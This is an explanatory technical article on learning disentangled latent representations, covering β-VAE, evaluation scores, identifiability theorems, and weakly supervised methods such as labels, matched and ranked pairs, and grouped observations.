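# Weak supervision and symmetry as aids to learning interpretable factorised representations

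## What is a factorised representation, and why are unlabelled data not enough?

A factorised representation encodes data so that each underlying property has its own place in the code. For example, each image in a collection might show one shape on a black background, with the shape's size, colour (from red to blue) and position varying between images. Properties that can change by themselves, and whose changes show in the data, are called factors of variation. A computer receives only the pixels, several thousand numbers per image, none of which is the size of the shape. An encoder is a function, usually a neural network, that turns the pixels into a short list of numbers called the latent code. A decoder turns a latent code back into an image. Each number in the code is a coordinate. The code is factorised if size has one coordinate to itself, colour another, and position a block of two,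 so that enlarging the shape changes only the size coordinate. Most of the literature calls such a code "disentangled" and a code that mixes the factors "entangled".

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, described learning an "interpretable factorised" representation without supervision as an important precursor of AI that learns and reasons as people do. A person could read a factorised code because each coordinate would have a meaning. The same code could serve many tasks, because it isn't built for any one of them, and a new task should need fewer labelled examples. For example, a program that sorts shapes by size would only have to find the coordinate for size. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, list other hoped-for uses from earlier work, including removing a nuisance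 factor and asking how an image would look if one factor had been different.

If every image came with a label for every factor, learning factorised representations would be ordinary supervised learning. But labels are expensive, and for many kinds of data nobody has a list of the factors, so researchers hoped to learn the representations from the images alone. A theorem and a large experiment, both from 2019, explain why most researchers now add weak supervision or an inductive bias. Weak supervision is information that falls short of labels for every factor. An inductive bias is an assumption built into a model or its training that steers training towards some solutions over others.

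### The variational autoencoder and the β-VAE

Most of the methods start from the variational autoencoder, or VAE, which Kingma and Welling introduced in 2013. Its encoder does not assign a single point to an image. For each coordinate it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which together define a normal (Gaussian) distribution. During training the program draws a value z = μ + σε, where ε is standard normal noise, and the decoder has to rebuild the image from these noisy values. Training maximises

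(reconstruction quality) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

Here reconstruction quality is the average log-probability that the decoder assigns to the original image x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution q(z|x) is from a fixed reference distribution p(z), the prior. The usual prior makes every coordinate an independent standard normal variable. The KL penalty is then zero only if the encoder outputs mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image, and such a code carries no information about the image. The penalty therefore discourages the encoder from putting information in the code. After training, researchers usually discard the noise and use the means as the code.

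The β-VAE multiplies the penalty by a number β, usually greater than 1; with β = 1 it is the ordinary VAE. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, trained both on images of a blurred white dot that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. The ordinary VAE spread the two factors over four coordinates, while a β-VAE with β = 150 used two. The larger penalty lets less information through the code, which makes the reconstructions worse.

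Burgess and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why penalising information separates the factors. Some factors affect the pixels more than others. Placing a shape a few pixels off makes the reconstruction much worse, while a slightly wrong angle does little harm, so a model that can pass on only a little information will encode position first. To test this, they gave a simplified model the true factors of dSprites, a standard data set of white figures that vary in shape, scale, rotation and position, and slowly raised the amount of information it could pass on. Below 5 nats (a nat is about 1.4 bits), the model encoded only position. It added scale at about 6 nats, and shape and rotation later. Because the encoder's noise is independent in each coordinate, the model can give two factors different precision only by putting them in different coordinates, and they argue that this aligns the coordinates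 with the factors.

The account is plausible, but it does not explain why a model would prefer the horizontal and vertical axes to a tilted pair when the two factors matter equally. In the same test, horizontal and vertical position always received equal shares of the budget. The β-VAE also relies on some human knowledge of the factors. Higgins and colleagues proposed choosing β with the help of weakly labelled data or, where there are none, by looking at the pictures.

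### Two scores: MIG and DCI

Researchers compare codes using scores, which are better than visual inspection. Two common scores, MIG and DCI, both require the true factors, so most evaluations use synthetic images.

Chen and colleagues proposed the mutual information gap (MIG) in 2018. The mutual information between two quantities is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For each factor, one finds the two coordinates that have the highest mutual information with it, subtracts the lower value from the higher, and divides by the factor's total uncertainty. The MIG is the average result over all factors. The size of the shape, for example, contributes 1 if one coordinate determines it and the others carry no information about it, and 0 if the two most informative coordinates are equally informative.

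In *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, Eastwood and Williams (2018) proposed measuring disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI) separately. They train a predictor for each factor from the code and record each coordinate's importance to each prediction. Disentanglement is high if each coordinate matters for only one factor. A coordinate's disentanglement score is 1 minus the entropy of its importances, so with two factors, a coordinate whose importance splits 90 to 10 scores 0.53, and one with an even split scores 0. Completeness is high if each factor depends on only one coordinate. Informativeness is measured by the prediction error. Locatello and colleagues use only the disentanglement score, which they call "DCI Disentanglement".

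Eastwood and Williams consider a code ideal if it equals the list of true factors up to reordering and rescaling. How close a code appears to this ideal depends partly on the predictor used to measure it. Their β-VAE scored 0.66 on disentanglement with a linear predictor and 0.90 with a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

### Identifiability

Whether data can determine the factors is a question of identifiability. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a statistical model identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of data. They give a simulated coin as an example of a model that is not identifiable. The program draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ and reports heads if the number is not negative. The chance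 of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same chance as a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4, and the two settings cannot be distinguished by any number of tosses.

For latent codes, identifiability means that every model that perfectly fits the data recovers the same factors, up to some stated ambiguity. A little ambiguity always remains, but it doesn't stop the code from being factorised. The images don't determine whether size is the first or second coordinate, or whether that coordinate increases or decreases with size. In linear models, each coordinate can also be multiplied by a constant. In nonlinear models, it can be rescaled by any monotonic function, so a coordinate might record the logarithm of size instead of size itself.

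*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) distinguishes statistical from structural identifiability. A method has statistical identifiability if it arrives at the same representation on every run, up to a simple transformation. It has structural identifiability if that representation matches the latent variables that generated the data. A method that returns the same mixture of size and colour on every run is consistent, but its representation is not factorised.

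### A rotation that the data cannot reveal

Keep the position of the shape fixed, and measure its size z₁ and its colour z₂ in standard deviations from their averages. Suppose that both are standard normal and independent of each other. Turn the pair by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2,  u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

Each new variable has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is half the variance of z₂ minus half the variance of z₁, which is 0. Because u₁ and u₂ are linear combinations of independent normal variables, they are jointly normal, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. So u₁ and u₂ are independent standard normal variables, as z₁ and z₂ were.

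A new decoder can take u₁ and u₂, compute z₁ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2 and z₂ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2, and pass these to the old decoder. It draws the same images with the same frequencies, but neither of its coordinates represents size or colour alone. A shape one standard deviation above average in both has z = (1, 1) and u = (1.41, 0). Making it one standard deviation larger without changing its colour moves u to (2.12, −0.71), so both coordinates change. Raising u₁ alone by 1 makes the shape 0.71 standard deviations larger and shifts its colour by the same amount. MIG and the disentanglement part of DCI are both 0 for this code, although it fits the images exactly as well as the factorised code does.

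Statisticians have known this for decades as the rotation problem of factor analysis, the classical method that explains data as a linear mixture of normally distributed factors. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that VAEs have the same problem, because rotating the standard normal prior leaves it unchanged. If anything steers a β-VAE away from the rotated code, it is the independent noise in its encoder or the architecture of its networks. Both are inductive biases and do not come from the images.

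### From normal factors to any continuous factors

When the mixture is linear, independent component analysis (ICA) can recover the factors up to order and scale. It assumes that the factors are independent and not normal, which breaks the rotational symmetry. The same assumption does not identify the factors in nonlinear models, even though realistic factors are rarely normal, because a nonlinear function can first make any continuous factor normal and so restore the symmetry.

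Locatello and colleagues build their proof on this. Suppose that size and colour are uniform between 0 and 1. (A factor with some other distribution can be made uniform by replacing each value with the fraction of cases below it.) They convert each uniform value to the point on the standard normal scale that has that fraction of the distribution below it, rotate the resulting pair, and then reverse the conversions. A shape with size 0.84 and colour 0.50 becomes (1, 0) on the normal scale, (0.71, −0.71) after a 45-degree rotation, and (0.76, 0.24) back on the uniform scale. If its size had been 0.50, the result would have been (0.50, 0.50). The new coordinates are still uniform and independent, but both change when only size changes.

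For more than two factors, an orthogonal matrix (one that preserves lengths and angles) with no zero entries replaces the 45-degree turn. Locatello and colleagues construct such matrices using a free parameter, so there are infinitely many. They prove that for any two or more independent factors z with a probability density, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, while every coordinate of f(z) depends on every factor almost everywhere.

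Suppose a method sees only images and returns a code that matches size and colour perfectly. The same images could also have come from a world in which the true factors are u₁ and u₂. The method would return the same code there, but that code is entangled with respect to u₁ and u₂. It cannot be right in both cases, and more images would not show which factors are the true ones.

The idea is older than deep learning. In 1952 Darmois took two observed quantities x₁ and x₂ and replaced x₂ by its rank among all cases with the same x₁:

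g(ξ₁, ξ₂) = P(x₂ < ξ₂ | x₁ = ξ₁).

The rank is uniform for every value of x₁, so it is independent of x₁. Judged by independence alone, x₁ could be one of the true factors, but so could a mixture of x₁ and x₂, since the same construction works after an initial mixing. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that there are always infinitely many solutions unless the mixing function is limited. In his list of *Publications*, Hyvärinen summarises the 1999 journal version as showing that the solution is "highly non-unique" if the data have no temporal structure. Hyvärinen and colleagues regard the 2019 theorem as a slight variation on Darmois. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge the earlier work and claim that the explicit construction of codes completely entangled with one another is new.

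The theorem assumes that the factors have a density, so strictly it doesn't cover a factor with a finite list of values, such as a shape that can be a square, ellipse or heart. It also covers only independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. Finally, it concerns arbitrary generative models. The images that people care about may have a structure that rules out the rotated world, and a model with a matching assumption could exploit that structure. For instance, *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) claims identifiability for decoders in which small changes to different coordinates move the image in perpendicular directions. Such an assumption may single out a unique code, but it helps only if it also holds for the data.

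### The experiment with 12,000 models

The methods of the day may already have contained suitable but unstated assumptions. Locatello and colleagues tested this in the same paper by training 12,600 models on seven data sets. They used six methods, the β-VAE and five relatives that penalise the code in other ways, and ran each on every data set at six strengths of its penalty, with 50 random seeds per strength (a seed fixes the starting weights and other random elements of training). The data sets were dSprites, three variants of it with random colours, noise or patches of Munch's *The Scream* in the background, and three collections of pictures of cars, toys and simple 3D scenes. Every model had the same architecture and ten coordinates.

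No method consistently scored best. Method explained on average 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. With a lucky seed, a run at a bad penalty strength often scored higher than an unlucky run at a good one.

This would matter less if one could recognise the lucky runs. Locatello and colleagues checked whether they could identify the better codes from quantities available without labels, such as the reconstruction error or the size of the KL penalty, and found no clear pattern. They also tried choosing the method and strength on data with known factors, then reusing those settings. With a new seed but the same data set and score, the chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly picked model in 80.7% of trials. The figure fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9%, barely better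 than chance, when the score was different too.

Most of the penalties made the coordinates uncorrelated in the noisy codes drawn during training, as intended. But researchers use the means of these codes as the representation, and correlations between the coordinates of the means mostly grew as the penalty got stronger.

Codes with higher scores also did not reliably help predictors learn new tasks from less data. Locatello and colleagues measured this for each code by dividing a predictor's accuracy after 100 labelled examples by its accuracy after 10,000. They advise caution about this result, because methods that seldom produce factorised codes are a poor test of how useful such codes are. They also list other limits of the study: mostly synthetic images, a single type of network, and independent factors with all values equally common. Such data are simpler than real-world data, so their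 difficulty is unlikely to explain why the results were unstable.

Locatello and colleagues recommended moving beyond purely unsupervised learning. They named interaction with the world, temporal structure and knowledge of which observations belong together as promising aids.

### Symmetries

Another aid is knowing how the world can be transformed. Explaining this requires some mathematical vocabulary, which a point on a ring can illustrate.

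The point can move round the ring by any angle. These rotations form a symmetry group, which is a set of reversible transformations that change some properties and leave others alone. Doing any two of them in succession is equivalent to another transformation in the set. For example, a turn of 90 degrees followed by a turn of 300 degrees is equivalent to a turn of 30 degrees, which a turn of −30 degrees undoes. The rotations change where the point is but not, say, its colour.

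A group action is a rule for what each transformation does to each state, observation or code. A rotation by an angle a acts differently on each of these. It changes the state by adding a to the point's position θ, and it replaces the image of the point at θ with the image of the point at θ + a. Its action on codes depends on the code used. If the code is the pair (cos θ, sin θ), the rotation multiplies it by a 2 × 2 rotation matrix. An encoder is equivariant if rotating the point and then encoding the new image gives the same result as encoding the old image and then rotating the code.

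The ring also shows why some factors need a block of coordinates. A single coordinate for the angle has to jump somewhere, so the nearly identical images at 359 and 0 degrees get codes that are far apart. Eastwood and Williams met this problem with pictures of a teapot seen from all sides. Their models spread the viewing angle over several coordinates, some of which resembled its sine and cosine.

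If the point's colour also varies, around a colour wheel, each transformation of this world is a pair (a, b) that moves the point by a and shifts its colour by b. The pairs form a direct product, a group built from smaller groups that act independently. A factorised code for this world could have four coordinates, two that respond only to a and two that respond only to b. Eastwood and Williams likewise expect that when an object moves, the position coordinates of any properly factorised code change accordingly and the others stay the same.

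The word "group" has a second, unrelated use in this literature. Locatello and colleagues use "grouping information" to mean knowing that certain observations belong together, such as several images in which a shape has the same size. Unlike a mathematical group, such a collection has no transformations to combine or reverse. Calling these collections "grouped observations" reserves "group" for the mathematical sense.

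## What do partial labels and annotated pairs guarantee?

A code that mixes size and colour by rotation can fit a collection of images perfectly, but it can fail when the model must also reproduce some facts about the factors. Suppose every image is labelled with the size of its shape, and the model must generate images along with values of its first coordinate, so that these pairs look like real images with their sizes. A coordinate that mixes size with colour fails, because shapes with the same coordinate value would have different sizes. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) built a general framework on this idea in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*. They treat weak supervision as extra data that the model has to match, and prove what a perfect match implies for each coordinate.

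### Labels, matched pairs and ranked pairs

Shu and colleagues assume a true generator g*, which turns the factors into an image, and a true encoder e*, which recovers every factor from the image. The model has its own generator g and encoder e, and its code has a coordinate for each factor. They consider three kinds of supervision.

Restricted labelling supplies the values of some factors but not others. A collection of handwritten digits, for example, usually has labels for the digit but none for the handwriting. (Concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts and then derive an answer from them, also rely on such labels.)

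Match pairing supplies two images that agree on certain known factors, without giving the factors' values. It is easier to find photographs of different people wearing the same glasses than to define labels for styles of glasses. The model generates such a pair by sampling the shared coordinates once and the remaining coordinates separately for each image. In a share pair only one named factor agrees, and in a change pair only one differs. The later paper *Symbolic Disentangled Representations for Images* (2024) also uses change pairs, but without sampling coordinates to generate matching ones. It encodes two objects that differ in one factor, exchanges the corresponding parts of their codes, and requires the decoder to reconstruct each object from the other's modified code.

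Rank pairing supplies two independently chosen images and records which has the higher value of one factor. People can often see which of two objects is larger without being able to measure either. Rank pairing only works for a factor with a single ordered scale, so it suits size but not shape.

### Consistency and restrictiveness

A factorised code needs coordinates that are both consistent and restricted. A size coordinate is consistent if holding it constant keeps the size of the shape constant, whatever happens to the other coordinates. It is restricted if changing it changes only the size.

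For the exact definitions, let I be a set of factors, z the coordinates assigned to them, and w all the other coordinates. To test consistency, draw z once, then draw w and w′ independently given z. The coordinates z are consistent with the factors in I if

E ‖ e*_I(g(z, w)) − e*_I(g(z, w′)) ‖² = 0,

where e*_I reads the factors in I off the generated image and E is the average over all draws. To test restrictiveness, draw w once, then draw z and z′ independently given w. The coordinates z are restricted to the factors in I if

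E ‖ e*_rest(g(z, w)) − e*_rest(g(z′, w)) ‖² = 0,

where e*_rest reads off all the factors outside I.

Neither consistency nor restrictiveness implies the other. Suppose a generator computes size = z₁ + z₂ and colour = z₂. Changing z₁ alone changes the size but not the colour, so z₁ is restricted to size. It is not consistent with size, because the size can still change with z₂ when z₁ is fixed. z₂ is consistent with colour, because fixing z₂ fixes the colour, but it is not restricted to colour, because changing z₂ also changes the size.

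The definitions don't require the factors to be independent. If large shapes in a collection tend to be red, a perfect size coordinate carries some information about colour, and a score based on mutual information may penalise this. Consistency depends only on whether the size stays the same when the other coordinates change.

### Rules for combining guarantees

Write C(I) for "the coordinates of I are consistent" and R(I) for "the coordinates of I are restricted". Shu and colleagues prove several rules that derive new guarantees from old ones:

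| Rule | Statement |
|---|---|
| Complement | C(I) holds exactly when R(all factors outside I) holds |
| Union | C(I) and C(J) imply C(I ∪ J), and likewise for R |
| Intersection | C(I) and C(J) imply C(I ∩ J), and likewise for R |
| Full factorisation | If C holds for every single factor, so does R, and conversely |

The complement rule follows from the definitions. Both C(size) and R(everything except size) mean that redrawing the other coordinates leaves the size unchanged.

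The intersection rule is useful when no data about a single factor is available. Suppose there are three factors and a model is consistent on {1, 2} and on {2, 3}. The complement rule implies that coordinate 3 is restricted to factor 3 and coordinate 1 to factor 1. By the union rule, changing coordinates 1 and 3 together can change only factors 1 and 3. Applying the complement rule again shows that the model is consistent on factor 2, even though no data set covered factor 2 alone.

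Full factorisation follows in a similar way. If each of the three coordinates is consistent, then {2, 3} is consistent by union, so coordinate 1 is restricted. By the same argument, coordinates 2 and 3 are also restricted.

The union rule for restrictiveness, and with it the intersection rule for consistency, assumes that any combination of factors that occurs can be reached from any other by changing the factors in I or those in J, one set at a time. Every combination along the way must also occur. Suppose that a collection contains only small red shapes and large blue ones, with a range of sizes and shades in each group. Changing size alone or colour alone cannot lead from one group to the other. A model could therefore make the background depend on the group, so that the background could change only when the size and colour coordinates changed together.

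### What supervising one factor guarantees

The main theorem covers all three kinds of supervision. If a model perfectly matches the distribution of the images together with the labels, matched pairs or rankings for a set of factors, its coordinates for those factors are consistent.

If a model reproduces the distribution of share pairs exactly, its size coordinate is consistent, meaning that images generated with the same size coordinate have the same size. The model generates each pair by drawing the size coordinate once and the other coordinates twice. The two images in a real share pair always have the same size, so the two images in a generated pair must too. For rankings, if two images with the same size coordinate could differ in size, the model would put some generated pairs in the wrong order, which never happens in the real data.

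The two examples in a change pair for size share every factor except size. The theorem therefore gives consistency on all the other factors together, which implies restrictiveness on size by the complement rule. Change pairs thus guarantee that moving the size coordinate changes no factor other than size, whereas share pairs guarantee that size stays fixed when its coordinate does.

Labels for a factor do not guarantee both. To see why, take two independent factors, content S₁ and style S₂, each a position on a circle of circumference 1, with all positions equally likely. Every image has a label for its content, and none has a label for its style. Now consider a model with the code

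Z₁ = S₁,  Z₂ = S₂ − S₁ (mod 1),

where "mod 1" means that positions wrap round from 1 to 0. The generator recovers the style as Z₁ + Z₂ (mod 1). For every value of the content, Z₂ is equally likely to be anywhere on the circle, so Z₁ and Z₂ are independent and uniform, as the true factors are. The model produces the right images with the right labels and the right frequencies.

An image with S₁ = 0.2 and S₂ = 0.5 has Z₂ = 0.3. Someone who wants the same style with different content would keep Z₂ at 0.3 and move Z₁ to 0.6, but the generator computes a style of 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 instead of 0.5. The content coordinate is consistent but not restricted. More labelled images would not reveal this problem, and neither would share pairs or rankings for content.

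Shu and colleagues prove the negative result with a disc in place of the style circle. The content is an angle, the style is a point in the disc, and the generator rotates the point by the content angle. The disc keeps the encoder continuous, as their assumptions require, while the circle would make it discontinuous where the style coordinate jumps from 1 back to 0.

Change pairs for content would rule out the faulty code, as would labels for both content and style. A real change pair might have content 0.2 and 0.6, with style 0.5 in both images. If the model drew Z₂ = 0.3 for both images, it would generate styles of 0.5 and 0.9, but the two styles in a real pair are equal.

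These guarantees hold for every generator g* that meets the assumptions, so they do not depend on a network's bias towards the right code. The assumptions are strong, however. The match has to be perfect, every factor has to be recoverable from the image, and the factors outside a matched set have to vary freely. Two photographs of a person taken on the same day may share clothes and lighting as well as identity, so they are not share pairs for identity. Even under these assumptions, pairs do not determine the scale of a coordinate, and supervising two factors as a unit may not separate them from each other.

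### Experiments with GANs

Shu and colleagues tested the theory on five of the seven data sets that Locatello and colleagues used. They trained generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce data that a second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish from real data. For pairs, the discriminator receives both images at once. A GAN has no encoder, so they trained one afterwards to invert the generator and computed all the scores from this encoder.

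The consistency score compares how much a coordinate varies between images that share the same value of its factor with how much it varies between random images. It equals 1 if the coordinate never changes while the factor is fixed. The restrictiveness score is analogous.

The largest set of tests used Shapes3D, a collection of simple 3D scenes that each show one object in a room. The scenes vary in six factors: floor colour, wall colour, object colour, object size, object type and viewing angle. Each model received supervision aimed at a single factor. There were 32 training configurations for each combination of factor and supervision type (labels, share pairs, change pairs or rankings). Another 96 models tested the intersection rule with two sets of change pairs that overlapped in one factor, for a total of 864 models.

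As the theory predicts, each kind of supervision gave the highest score for the factor it targeted. The intersection rule held in five of its six tests. Shu and colleagues attribute the exception to a discriminator setting under which the GAN failed to match the data.

Shu and colleagues also compared the consistency and restrictiveness scores across all 864 models. The scores were strongly correlated, even though each model had supervision for only one of the two properties. A coordinate that kept its factor fixed usually did not affect the other factors either. The supervision does not guarantee this, so they attribute it to the models' inductive bias. Why the bias takes this form is unknown. One possible reason is that the code in the circle example requires the generator to add the content back to the style, and training may not tend to discover this extra calculation.

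The correlation had probably misled earlier researchers. Several papers between 2014 and 2019 used only labels or share pairs for a factor and treated this as enough to isolate it. Their models often did isolate it, but partly because of the networks' own bias, which is not dependable. Among the models that Locatello and colleagues had trained without supervision, Shu and colleagues found one with a coordinate whose value always determined the object's colour, but changing that coordinate also changed the object's type. In another model, changing a coordinate changed only the colour, but the same value gave different colours depending on the other factors.

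In the last experiment, the models received share pairs, change pairs or rankings for every factor, which in theory guarantees a fully factorised code. MIG scores were consistently high on the five data sets. These models beat an unsupervised GAN on almost all of the six scores tested, and in some cases beat one given all the true labels. In a few Shapes3D configurations, the models had difficulty matching all six sets of pairs at once.

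Pairs also help in choosing a model. Locatello and colleagues found no way to recognise a good run without labels. Consistency and restrictiveness can be measured from pairs alone, and Shu and colleagues found that averages of these measures tracked the standard scores well enough to guide the choice of settings.

### Coarse labels

People often have labels that are cruder than the theorem requires, or that describe the world in different terms from the program that made the images. In *WeLa-VAE*, Margonis, Davvetas and Klampanos (2020) used images of a white blob whose position can be described equally well by horizontal and vertical coordinates or by distance and angle from a corner. A VAE with a penalty on dependence between its latent coordinates learned the horizontal and vertical axes in its best runs. They then divided the canvas into a few distance zones and a few angle zones, and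 trained a model to reproduce each image along with its zones.

With three zones of each kind, the best of 50 runs learned one coordinate for distance and one for angle. The labels had changed which valid factorisation the model learned. But a zone label is the same throughout its zone, so it can't determine how a coordinate should vary within the zone. That depended on the penalty and the network, and Margonis and colleagues needed the true positions to find the best run. Their encoder also takes the labels as input, so someone has to label each new image before encoding it.

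### Grouped observations

Many image collections are already grouped, for example into photographs of the same person. Methods for grouped images usually divide the code into a content block, which all images in a group share, and a style block, which is specific to each image. In the theorem's terms, these methods use matched pairs for content. A perfect match would guarantee that fixing the content code fixes the content, so changing the style code changes only the style.

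*Multi-Level Variational Autoencoder* (Bouchacourt, Tomioka and Nowozin, 2017) introduced the ML-VAE. Its encoder produces a normal distribution over content for each image, and the method multiplies these to get one normal distribution for the whole set. The combined precision (1 divided by the variance) is the sum of the individual precisions, so each added image makes the estimate more certain. The combined mean is the average of the individual means, weighted by precision. For example, if one image gives a mean of 1 with variance 1 and another gives a mean of 4 with variance 0.5, the precisions are 1 and 2, so the combined variance is 1/3 and the combined mean is (1 × 1 + 2 × 4)/3 = 3. The decoder then rebuilds each image from the shared content code and that image's own style code.

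Bouchacourt and colleagues trained the ML-VAE on handwritten digits sorted by digit and on photographs of celebrities sorted by identity. They tested it on 25,000 people who did not appear in training. A classifier could identify these people from the content code about as well as from the whole code of an ordinary VAE, while the style code revealed little about identity.

*A simple probabilistic deep generative model for learning generalizable disentangled representations* (Hosoya, 2018) introduces GVAE, which replaces the product with a plain average of the means and variances. In the example above, this average gives a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 0.75. Hosoya found GVAE easier to train. ML-VAE runs often ended with every content mean at 0, which makes the content code useless, or with every variance at 1, which makes the weighting pointless. When he classified images of new faces and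 chairs from a few examples, GVAE did better on average, although the best ML-VAE runs matched it. ML-VAE did moderately better on frames from videos of people walking.

Both methods depend on more than the grouping. Hosoya reports that the style code had to be very small, with 3 coordinates compared with 100 for content. A larger style code learned everything about the image and left the content code empty. The theorem rules this out when the model matches the data perfectly, since a model that stores identity in the style code would generate pairs of different people. Actual training does not reach a perfect match, so keeping identity out of the style code also depends on limiting its size.

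Tran, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues (2021), in *Weakly-Supervised Group Disentanglement Using Total Correlation*, observed a similar collapse. They trained a GVAE on Shapes3D with the object's colour, size and type as content. The style block captured the colour, and the content block held little information about size and type. The model's MIG was still 0.55, because MIG does not measure which block contains a factor. They also found that ML-VAE and GVAE were sensitive to the number of images per set.

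In *Group-Disentangled Representation Learning with Weakly-Supervised Regularization*, Tran, Khasahmadi and colleagues (2021) proposed GroupVAE. Averaging allows two images of the same content to have quite different individual codes. GroupVAE instead adds a penalty on the difference between them:

loss = (VAE loss for both images) + γ · KL(q(z|x) ‖ q(z′|x′)),

where z and z′ are the codes for whatever the images x and x′ share, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. If all pairs shared their content, the model could avoid the penalty by giving every image the same content code. The training therefore alternates between pairs that share content and pairs that share style. To compare methods, Tran and colleagues used a variant of MIG, called group-MIG, which is high only if the information about content and style is in the right blocks. The median scores were:

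| Method | 3D Cars | Shapes3D | dSprites |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-VAE | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| GVAE | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| GroupVAE | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

The comparison somewhat favours GroupVAE, because the other two methods average over content only. Pairs that share style provide the half of the guarantee that pairs sharing content do not, so some of GroupVAE's improvement may come from the additional annotation rather than the penalty.

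### What the annotation costs

Bouchacourt and colleagues call grouping inexpensive, and this was true of their celebrity photographs, which came from search engine results sorted by the name in the query. Hosoya notes that sets can also come from class labels or neighbouring video frames. But "content" then means whatever the members of a set share. In his face images, this included clothes and hair as well as the person, so the grouping gave no basis for separating them in the content code.

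Sets that share style are harder to find because few archives sort photographs of different people by pose and lighting. Tran and colleagues list as a limitation that GroupVAE requires information about what is shared throughout the data set. Share or change pairs for every factor are harder still to collect, although a program that renders synthetic scenes can produce them at will. Pairs would be easier to collect without recording what they share, but the theorem does not cover such pairs.

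Models trained on images and text could reduce the need for new annotation, because captions already exist. But each caption mentions only part of what its image shows. *SmartCLIP* (2025) treats a caption as a mask that selects some blocks of the image's code. If a picture contains a bear, a chair and a pen, a caption about the bear should match only the bear's block. *SmartCLIP* claims identifiability guarantees for this set-up, including for concepts finer than those the training captions single out. Its aim is similar to that of the intersection rule.

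A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, can also write the annotations itself. Barami, Berman and colleagues (2025), in *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic*, had one compare pairs of videos and describe the differences. A language model clustered the answers into factors, and the vision-language model then assigned each video a value for every factor. They checked its answers against human annotations for 100 videos of talking faces:

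| Factor | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Sex | 1.00 |
| Background | 0.92 |
| Hair colour | 0.84 |
| Hair style | 0.81 |
| Lighting | 0.72 |
| Shirt colour | 0.63 |

Barami and colleagues suggest that lighting and shirt colour scored low because they are visually ambiguous, which makes them hard for people too. They used the annotations to evaluate factorised codes, not to train them. Moderate accuracy may be enough for evaluation, because on two synthetic data sets the automatic evaluation ranked the methods in almost the same order as evaluation with the true labels did.

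Training on pairs would require more accurate labels, because a pair is reliable only if both of its labels are. If errors in different videos are independent, both hair-colour labels are right in 0.84², or 71%, of random pairs, and both shirt-colour labels are right in only 40%. A change pair also needs correct labels for every factor that is supposed to stay the same.

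## Do pairs suffice when nobody records what changed?

Two frames from a video of a robot arm usually differ in only a few ways, such as the angle of one joint and the lighting. Such pairs are easy to collect, but nobody records which factors changed. Locatello, Poole and colleagues proved in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) that such pairs can be enough to learn a factorised code. Their theorem requires knowing how many factors changed, but not which ones.

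The shapes that vary in size and colour show why this is possible. Single images cannot rule out the code that rotates size and colour by 45 degrees. Suppose the images come in pairs that differ only in size or only in colour. Making a shape one standard deviation larger changes the factorised code by (1, 0) and the rotated code by (0.71, −0.71). If the model must explain every pair by changing a single coordinate, it cannot use the rotated code.

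### The theorem

The theorem is about pairs made in the following way. Draw values for all d factors and generate the image x₁. Choose a random set S of d − k factors to share, draw new values for the other k, and generate x₂. The learner sees x₁ and x₂ but not S. The assumptions are:

- The factors are independent and continuous, and all have the same distribution. (Having the same distribution is no real restriction, because rescaling can make any continuous factor uniform.)
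- The function that generates the images is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse. Every factor, including any noise, is therefore recoverable from the image.
- The number k is the same for every pair, and the learner knows it.
- For every factor i, two independently drawn shared sets have a positive probability of having i in common and nothing else.

Given unlimited pairs, any model that meets these assumptions and matches the distribution of pairs exactly has a factorised code, in which each coordinate is a one-to-one function of a single factor. The order of the coordinates is not determined, so someone still has to find out which one represents size.

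Locatello and colleagues say their assumptions are strictly weaker than those of Shu and colleagues, because their pairs need no annotation. But they also assume that the factors are independent, which the definitions of consistency and restrictiveness do not require.

The proof starts from the pairs with one particular shared set S. A model that fits them must have a set T of d − k coordinates that are equal for both images. Redrawing the factors outside S never changes these coordinates, so they depend only on the factors in S. Suppose another shared set S′, with its own coordinates T′, has only factor i in common with S. A coordinate in both T and T′ can then depend only on i. Counting coordinates shows that there is exactly one such coordinate, and repeating the argument for every factor gives each its own. This is the intersection rule for annotated pairs, applied to sets that the model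 must infer.

The published proof also claims that, even with a single shared set, the coordinates outside T depend only on the changed factors. A variant of Shu and colleagues' disc example contradicts this. If the paired images share their content and the style consists of two independent normal factors, a code can rotate the style by an angle that depends on the content and still match every pair. The theorem still holds without the claim, because the overlaps already give every factor a coordinate.

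### The overlap condition

The condition on overlaps limits which pairs the theorem covers. Each shared set leaves out k of the d factors, so two of them together leave out at most 2k and have at least d − 2k in common. They can therefore overlap in exactly one factor only if k is at least (d − 1)/2. With the six factors of Shapes3D, at least three have to change in every pair. If only one changes, any two shared sets have at least four factors in common. With more than three factors, then, the theorem as stated does not cover pairs that differ in one factor. Yet the method works best on these pairs, and the appendix with the proof does not discuss the discrepancy.

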